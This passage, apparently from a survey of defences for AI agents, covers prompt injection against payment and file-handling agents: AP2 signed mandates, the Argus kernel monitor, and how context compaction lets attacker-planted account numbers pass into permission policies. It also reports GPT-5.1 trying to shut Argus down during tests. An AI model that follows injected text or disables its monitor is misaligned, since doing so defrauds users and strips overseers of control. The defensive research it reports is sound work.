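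Another remedy is to plan again partway through. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that writes a new plan when a subtask fails, but its planner receives only a standard failure report with no free text. The system solved 8 of 14 tasks. Many of the others required a detail that appeared only in a tool's output, such as the location of some data. The system could complete these tasks when the reports gave such details in free text, but that would let untrusted text reach the planner.

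### The travel refund

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a harder objection to isolation. They argue that if an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it, a design that cuts all dependence on outside text will ignore the approval even if it is real.

CaMeL does not have to ignore an email saying that a refund was approved. If the firm records approvals in its expenses system, the program can look up the refund and pay it only if the approval is recorded there. The email prompts the search, but its claim does not affect the result. The objection still applies when the department head approved the refund in conversation and only the email mentions the approval.

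In that case, the program could ask the quarantined model whether the email reports an approval, and pay if the answer is yes. The FIDES paper treats yes-or-no answers as fairly safe, because one bit of information is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. But a false "yes" is still enough to trigger the payment. The policy has to either trust the email's claim or reject it, and the proof about claims that an agent cannot verify shows that either choice will sometimes be wrong.

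Prudentia involves the user earlier. Before the main model reads an untrusted email, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the contents, which FIDES's rules then treat as trusted. The user can telephone the department head and get evidence that the agent did not have. Endorsement also saves effort. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a list of ten tasks, which would need ten separate approvals but only one endorsement. But if one of the tasks is fraudulent, a user who endorses the email without reading it carefully has authorised that task too, and the agent will not ask about it again.

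## Recording the user's request where other text cannot change it

Intent checks and CaMeL both start from the user's request, so they can fail if the software misidentifies that request. An agent's context mixes the user's words with documents from strangers and text from the model, so some designers keep a separate record of the request that neither the documents nor the agent can alter.

### Signed mandates for payments

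Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The protocol gives shops and banks evidence that a user approved what their agent is buying. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every language model as a potential attacker.

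The evidence consists of digitally signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate applies to one specific purchase.

In the documentation's example, a user wants a particular pair of shoes for at most $200:

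1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One names the shoes, the quantity and the shop, and the other limits the payment to $200 and to that shop. Both expire after an hour and work only with the agent's own signing key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows the terms to the user. Once she approves them, the software signs both mandates.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that states the item and its price of $199.
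4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which tie the user's terms to this checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout before it takes the money.

If c is the shop's signed checkout and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, both closed mandates contain

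h = H(c)

Any change to the item or the price changes h, so the checks fail. The credential provider also confirms, in cents, that 0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000. Ordinary code makes all these checks and must refuse any condition it does not recognise. If the user stays until the end, she can approve the final cart herself without an open mandate.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved these exact terms and that nobody has changed them since. The key may belong to the user, but in the shoe example it belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the shop has to trust that the company asked her. In either case, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

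The signature does not prove that the agent chose well. If the mandate listed a second shop that sold the same shoes for $150, the agent could still pay $199, perhaps because of a misleading product page. AP2's designers accept this and rely on the limits to cap the loss.

The agent also drafts the terms, so text that misleads it before the user signs can influence what she signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-team study of the protocol, argues more generally that mandates protect a payment's execution but not the reasoning that produces the mandates. The main safeguard is then the user's reading of the terms. A screen that names a shop, an item and a price is probably easier to judge than a shell command, but Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to assume people will read it.

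For repeated payments, a mandate can include a total budget B. A new payment a passes only if

a + (sum of earlier payments) ≤ B

ScopeGate's ceiling, by contrast, applies to each payment separately. The protocol is less strict about reusing a one-off mandate. It forbids the agent's software from doing so but lets payment companies choose whether to reject duplicates.

If the finance manager's bank required a signed mandate for every payment by an agent, it would reject the £1,200 payment, because she had asked only for a summary and signed no mandate for the payment. The supplier's claim that she had agreed would make no difference. But mandates cover only payments, so they would not protect the order records.

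### Argus: a request that the operating system saw

In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to files, programs and network connections. Their system, Argus, runs partly in the Linux kernel, where the agent cannot alter it. Argus is unrelated to the ARGUS guard that looks for a chain of harmless causes.

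Argus reads the messages that the agent's software sends to the model, but does not rely on their labels to identify the user's request. It accepts text as the request only if the kernel also detected that text arriving through a channel the user controls, such as the keyboard or the command that started the agent. Web pages and tool results never arrive through these channels.

The rest of the conversation gives the agent no authority, including text the model wrote. A model often repeats names and addresses from the documents it reads, so if Argus accepted the model's words as evidence of the user's intent, a stranger could get a target approved by putting it in a document for the model to repeat.

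A language model converts the user's request into a list of permissions, and ordinary software removes from the list any file or website that the user did not name word for word. The agent may read a named file, but may change or delete it only if the user asked for that in the request. The agent also gets broad rights inside its working folder and access to a short list of common services.

Argus pauses any other attempt to send data, change files outside the folder or delete files that existed before the session. A second language model, the auditor, then decides whether the task requires the action. If not, Argus stops the program responsible, and the agent can try another approach.

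Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
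| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is somewhat smaller than it looks. The detailed results imply that its attack success rate with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to shut Argus down, which the other rates leave out. Without them, the rate is 44.1%.

Argus causes few tasks to fail, especially compared with CaMeL, which completed 77.0% of tasks with GPT-5.1 and stopped slightly fewer attacks. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to start, not including the auditor's time for each decision.

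Argus protects least well when an attack resembles ordinary work. When the hostile text was in a web page, a file or search results, between 53% and 80% of attacks still succeeded on every model except Opus. The rules don't decide most of these cases, so they depend on the auditor's judgement. In six attacks designed to probe those rules, Argus lowered the success rate only for Opus.

Argus also trusts everything the user supplies, so hostile text that she pastes into her request becomes part of the record. Its network permissions cover the destinations of traffic but not its contents. If the manager names her bank's website, a payment to a thief would use the same permitted connection as a payment to her supplier.

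### When a summary replaces the user's words

Many other controls read the user's request from the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects permissions.

The researchers worked mainly with Progent, which treats the latest user message as the request and uses it to set a policy on which tools and argument values are permitted. When Claude Code compacts a session, it inserts the summary as a user message, as does Codex when it compacts a session locally. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Software like Progent would then treat a model's summary of the conversation, including details from strangers' documents, as the user's own words.

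In one example, Progent blocks a transfer requested in untrusted text. The summary lists the transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it.

Even a clear instruction from the user did not prevent the problem. In another test, the user stated her landlord's account number and asked about a notice from an attacker that gave a different one. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, she asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

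A better summary can help models catch planted instructions, but it helps less with planted facts such as an account number, which look like any other fact in a document. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly did not flag planted facts.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any software that has only the text and no record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a genuine document, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

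p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, software that accepts 95% of genuine documents must accept at least 85% of forgeries. This proof also covers texts that differ slightly, whereas the proof about claims an agent cannot verify covered only situations that look exactly alike.

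Progent could avoid summaries by keeping the policy it derived from the first request. But the user's later requests often need different permissions. With a fixed policy, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent derived a new policy for each request.

### Carrying the user's messages across compaction

Fei and colleagues instead give the agent the summary and Progent the user's original messages. Their gate works as follows:

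1. When a user message arrives, trusted software numbers it and adds a code that nobody can forge without a secret key.
2. At compaction, the software copies all these messages word for word and adds another code for the complete list in order.
3. Before Progent derives a new policy, the gate checks the codes and confirms that the numbers run from 1 to m, where m is the number of messages received so far. If any check fails, the policy permits no tool calls.

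The researchers replayed 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo, with these results:

| Source of the policy | Text the agent works from | Policies naming the attacker's account or address | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
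| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The gate's checks take less than half a millisecond per request. The agent is still a good deal less useful when it works from a summary, mostly because of the summary rather than the gate.

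Prohibitions need the same protection as permissions. If the manager authorises a payment and later cancels it, a record that omits the cancellation is worse than no record. When Fei and colleagues withheld a later user message, a version of the gate that did not count messages accepted the incomplete list in all 76 trials, while the full gate rejected it every time. The omissions were deliberate, so the test does not measure how often ordinary summaries lose a prohibition, the risk Anthropic warns about in auto mode.

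OpenAI made a similar but simpler change in October 2026. Guardian, a reviewer in Codex, now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. In tests with altered summaries, the earlier version approved 5 of the attacker's 33 actions and the new one approved none. Fei and colleagues built their own filter on the same principle, and it worked as well as their gate as long as the messages stayed inside one program. The filter failed when the record passed through files that the agent could edit. Their gate detects such edits, but nobody has yet tested it in a commercial product.

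### Passing authority between agents

When agents delegate, a model may also write instructions that would otherwise come from the user, as Claude Code does when it directs another agent. A protected record of the manager's request does not show which part of her authority the second agent needs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

*Delegation Without Trust* proposes that authority should only ever narrow as it passes from one agent to the next. Each agent holds a signed token that lists its permissions. When it delegates, a separate program called a broker issues a new token whose permissions satisfy

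cap₂ ⊆ cap₁

The new token expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token, without using a model. For example, if the manager's assistant asks another agent to read invoices, the second agent's token need not allow payments.

In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked second agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one credential. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the token listed only the actions for the subtask. The test included no live model, and the researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The test shows that the broker enforces narrow permissions, but not that an agent would choose them well. A hijacked main agent can still delegate any permission it has.

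### Vague requests

Suppose the manager tells her assistant to "deal with my invoices". A protected record would preserve those words exactly, but they don't specify a supplier, amount or deadline, so someone or something still has to decide which payments they permit.

In AP2, the agent proposes specific terms and the user approves them. A shop that finds the request too vague can also require the user to return and confirm. Argus asks its auditor about any destination the user did not name, and many of GLM-5.2's false alarms came from tasks where the agent had to find an address itself. Progent sometimes leaves the recipient open. In the tests with the gate, two to six of the 40 policies would have allowed the attacker's action because the user's request did not specify a recipient.

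The manager could give a more precise instruction, such as to pay approved suppliers up to £2,000 each and £5,000 in total, provided each invoice matches an order. AP2 has standard conditions for payees, amounts and budgets. It has none for matching an invoice to an order, so somebody would have to define one, and every company that checks the mandate would have to support it.

She would also have to anticipate exceptions. If a delivery arrived damaged, its invoice could still meet every condition she had set, and the assistant would have her signed authority to pay it.
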